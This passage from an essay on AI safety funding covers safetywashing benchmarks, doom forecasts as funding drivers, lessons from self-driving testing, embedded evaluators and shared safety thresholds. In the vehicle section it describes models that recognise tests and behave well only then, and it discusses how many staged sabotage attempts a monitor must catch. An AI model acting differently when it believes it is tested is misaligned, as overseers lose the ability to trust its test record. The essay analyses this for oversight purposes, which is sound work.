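*Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with both general capability and training compute. If a safety benchmark and a general knowledge test rank models in nearly the same order, a funder who has seen the knowledge results learns little from the safety scores. A company could also build a larger model, see its safety score rise, and present the improvement as a result of safety research, a practice the paper calls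 safetywashing. The paper proposes defining AI safety as a set of research goals that can be separated empirically from general improvements in capability.

The year before, NSF's call had similarly excluded projects that would increase safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on standard measures such as accuracy. The Princeton team that studied AI agents later followed the same reasoning when it tried to remove the success rate from its measures of reliability.

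The rule makes sense for deciding where to put extra money. If larger models will give fewer wrong drug doses anyway, a charity may do more good by funding research on a problem that larger models won't fix. But a patient benefits from a correct dose regardless of why the model improved, so a benchmark can measure something important to safety and still be a poor guide to funding.

A correlation between capability and safety scores also doesn't show what causes safety scores to rise. Companies may put the most safety training into their most capable models, because those have the most users and attract the most attention. Both scores would then rise together even if much of the improvement in safety came from the safety training. A better test would compare one model before and after a particular safety method is applied, or compare models of similar capability that had different safety training.

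A low correlation with capability also does not show that a benchmark is good. A benchmark with faulty answers could produce nearly random scores, which would correlate with nothing. A funder who simply picked the benchmarks least related to capability could end up supporting ones that measure nothing. The study is most useful as a reason to ask for a comparison with capability whenever a company announces progress on safety, and much less useful for ranking research topics.

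### Warnings as promises

Forecasts that AI could cause a catastrophe have brought much of this money into the field, so they look a lot like promissory visions themselves. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares the catastrophic vision with two others, using one text for each. For the catastrophic vision, it uses a problem statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superhuman AI to wipe out humanity if people cannot control its aims. The other two texts are a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed up technology, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on the harm AI already does to marginalised people.

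Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three texts narrow the range of policies people consider, because each presents the path of the technology as largely fixed. They cite Witschas, who wrote earlier that predictions of doom shape funding priorities in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Comparing three texts cannot show that funding changed, but the funders' own records come closer to showing it.

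Open Philanthropy began to support AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Berger writes that these grants "felt highly speculative". A forecast prompted the funding well before the systems it was meant to make safe existed, which is about as clear a case of a forecast directing research money as any in the history of driverless vehicles. Berger says that people who expected very powerful AI soon have predicted recent progress much better than he did, and Coefficient Giving now has a team preparing for the possibility that they are right.

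Warnings about AI can be true even when they are used to raise money for safety research. An engineer who warns that a dam will fail is also predicting the future to get money, and a town would be foolish to refuse just because the warning was persuasive. It should decide based on the evidence about the dam. Futurama deserves criticism because cars did not drive themselves in 1960. If they had, there would have been nothing wrong with persuading people that they would.

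A promise can help to make itself come true. Warnings are harder to judge, because a successful warning prevents the event that would have confirmed it. If no AI catastrophe has happened by 2050, safety researchers could sincerely say that their work succeeded, and critics could sincerely say that there was never any danger.

Funders can check nearer predictions if forecasters say in advance which abilities or behaviour should appear first. OpenAI defined its critical threshold for cybersecurity before Astra reached it. In *AI Forge*, DARPA treats as a practical problem a long-standing fear among people worried about catastrophe, that agents may recognise a test and behave differently during it. These developments make some steps of the argument more credible, but they do not establish that the last step, a loss of human control, will follow.

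Critics often complain that talk of catastrophe takes money from work on harms that exist today, such as surveillance and racial bias. Whether it does depends on what the donors would otherwise have funded. Coefficient Giving also pays for malaria prevention, housing reform and farm animal welfare, and Berger acknowledges that it still makes "some zero-sum budget decisions" between its causes. A dollar that it moves to AI safety is at least as likely to have come from one of those causes as from research on biased software. That could still be a serious loss, though not the one critics usually describe.

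People who warn about AI's risks may also gain from the warnings. Barkett finds that Altman and Amodei both admit to serious risks in their essays, but fit these admissions into an optimistic story. A firm that says its product could be dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Safety organisations have an interest too, because their grants depend on donors believing in the danger. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from people who would lose by finding a threat. OpenAI's result for Astra partly qualifies, since it obliged the company to add safeguards before release.

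### What carries over from vehicles

Waymo had strong reasons to prevent crashes, because a bad one could lead to a lawsuit or the loss of a permit. Once AI companies have customers, they will probably also pay to prevent some kinds of failure. If an AI agent mistakenly deletes a business's database, the business will complain, demand compensation and look for another supplier.

The argument is much weaker when the harm falls on someone else. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the criminal has no complaint as a customer, and the hospital has no contract with the AI company. A model that refuses more of these requests may also refuse some legitimate ones, so the company can lose sales by making its model safer. DARPA makes a related argument for *AI Forge*, that problems without an immediate commercial payoff remain "underfunded and under-explored". DARPA was justifying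 its own programme and had military uses in mind, but the reasoning also applies to hospitals.

Companies do spend some money on preventing harm to outsiders. OpenAI accepted the cost of extra monitoring and gave £5.6 million (roughly $7 million) to the Alignment Project, whose grants are open to researchers outside the company. The gift is small for a company of this size. By the figures Udinmwen reports, the agents of one or two of OpenAI's heaviest users could use that much worth of computing in a year.

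Vehicles are also a poor guide to deliberate misbehaviour. The formula for clean runs assumes that a machine is as likely to fail in a test as in service. That is reasonable for a car's brakes, but an AI model may be able to tell a test from real work and behave differently.

Suppose a model misbehaves on one real task in 1,000. If it treated tests in the same way, there would be only a 5 per cent chance of 3,000 test runs without any misbehaviour, so a clean record would be reassuring. Now suppose that the model recognises 95 per cent of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only 150 runs still resemble real work, and the chance of a clean record is

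e^(−0.001 × 150) ≈ 86 per cent

A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could have an excellent test record that showed almost nothing about its behaviour in real use. Running the same tests ten times as often would help much less than it should, and not at all if the model recognised every test. Researchers also need tests that a model cannot distinguish from real use, ways to examine its internal workings, and controls that limit the damage if it turns out to be untrustworthy. *AI Forge* includes all three. A funder who learned only that self-driving vehicles needed more test miles would overlook most of this work.

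The comparison holds up better on the third point, timing. Some safety research had to wait for capable models, just as reliability testing had to wait for vehicles better than those of 2004. Berger says that by early 2025 better AI had made experimental safety work easier, so the main limits on progress had become funding and talent rather than a shortage of useful approaches. On this account, part of the increase from $46 million to $157 million came from researchers having better models to study.

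The earlier money still helped train some of the people needed to run experiments once models were good enough for them. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that later became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The first cohort under that name had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and reports that more than 80 per cent of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security. (Berger discloses that his wife works at MATS.)

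Companies can also use the need for capable systems as an excuse to delay safety research. A company can always argue that its next model will be a better subject for this research than its present one, and this will usually be true. But the argument justifies waiting only if researchers have little left to learn from present models, which seems unlikely while agents still make unexplained mistakes on ordinary office work.

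### Evaluators inside companies and limits between them

Several proposals from 2026 would change incentives without adding much grant money. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes a secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, a procedure for disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication.

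This partly separates the people who promote a technology from those who judge it, which the automated highway consortium never did. The degree of separation depends on who chooses the assessor and who pays. An assessor paid by the company has a reason to keep the next report mild. A philanthropist or a government could pay instead, but the company would still control access to its models and could choose a different assessor next time.

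The prospect of a job can influence assessors as much as fees can. A person on a non-profit salary who might soon earn millions at an AI company has a reason to stay on good terms with it. OpenAI's rules include cooling-off periods, which should reduce this temptation if they are long enough. *AI Forge* would give university researchers access to advanced models and large amounts of computing power, so that fewer have to rely on an invitation from one company. AI companies would still have some influence, because eight of them helped to agree on the programme's research challenges.

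A more ambitious idea is to require developers to make progress on safety before building more capable systems. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a post by Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, describes a series of limits on how far AI systems can exceed human abilities. At each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The limits could rise as confidence in the safeguards grew.

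A shared limit could do more for safety research than another round of grants. A company that stops for three months to improve its safeguards now loses three months to its rivals. OpenAI argues that holding back alone puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, and Constantin reports that when OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic saw no need to do the same. Under a shared limit, a company without good safety evidence would fall behind. Its managers would have a commercial reason to pay for monitoring, testing and verification, much as a California permit gives a taxi company a reason to pay for crash prevention.

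What the money buys would depend on the exact threshold and what a company must do to pass, and OpenAI has left both open. It wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model. Under a vague standard, money would go to tests that look impressive but prove little. Suppose a developer stages ten attempts at sabotage and its monitor catches all ten. A monitor that misses a quarter of all attempts would still have a 6 per cent chance of that result. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor misses no more than one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 staged attempts without a miss, and the attempts would have to resemble what a real model might try.

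Developers would also need to agree on when a model had reached a limit. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, but a company could make a model better at acting as an agent without making it much better at predicting text, so developers would have to rely heavily on the other tests.

Someone would also have to enforce the limits. A voluntary agreement gives each company a reason to interpret its own results generously, especially if it believes a rival is doing so. OpenAI's proposal would be much stronger if an authority could stop one company's next training run but leave its existing products on sale, the AI equivalent of California's freeway ban on Waymo.
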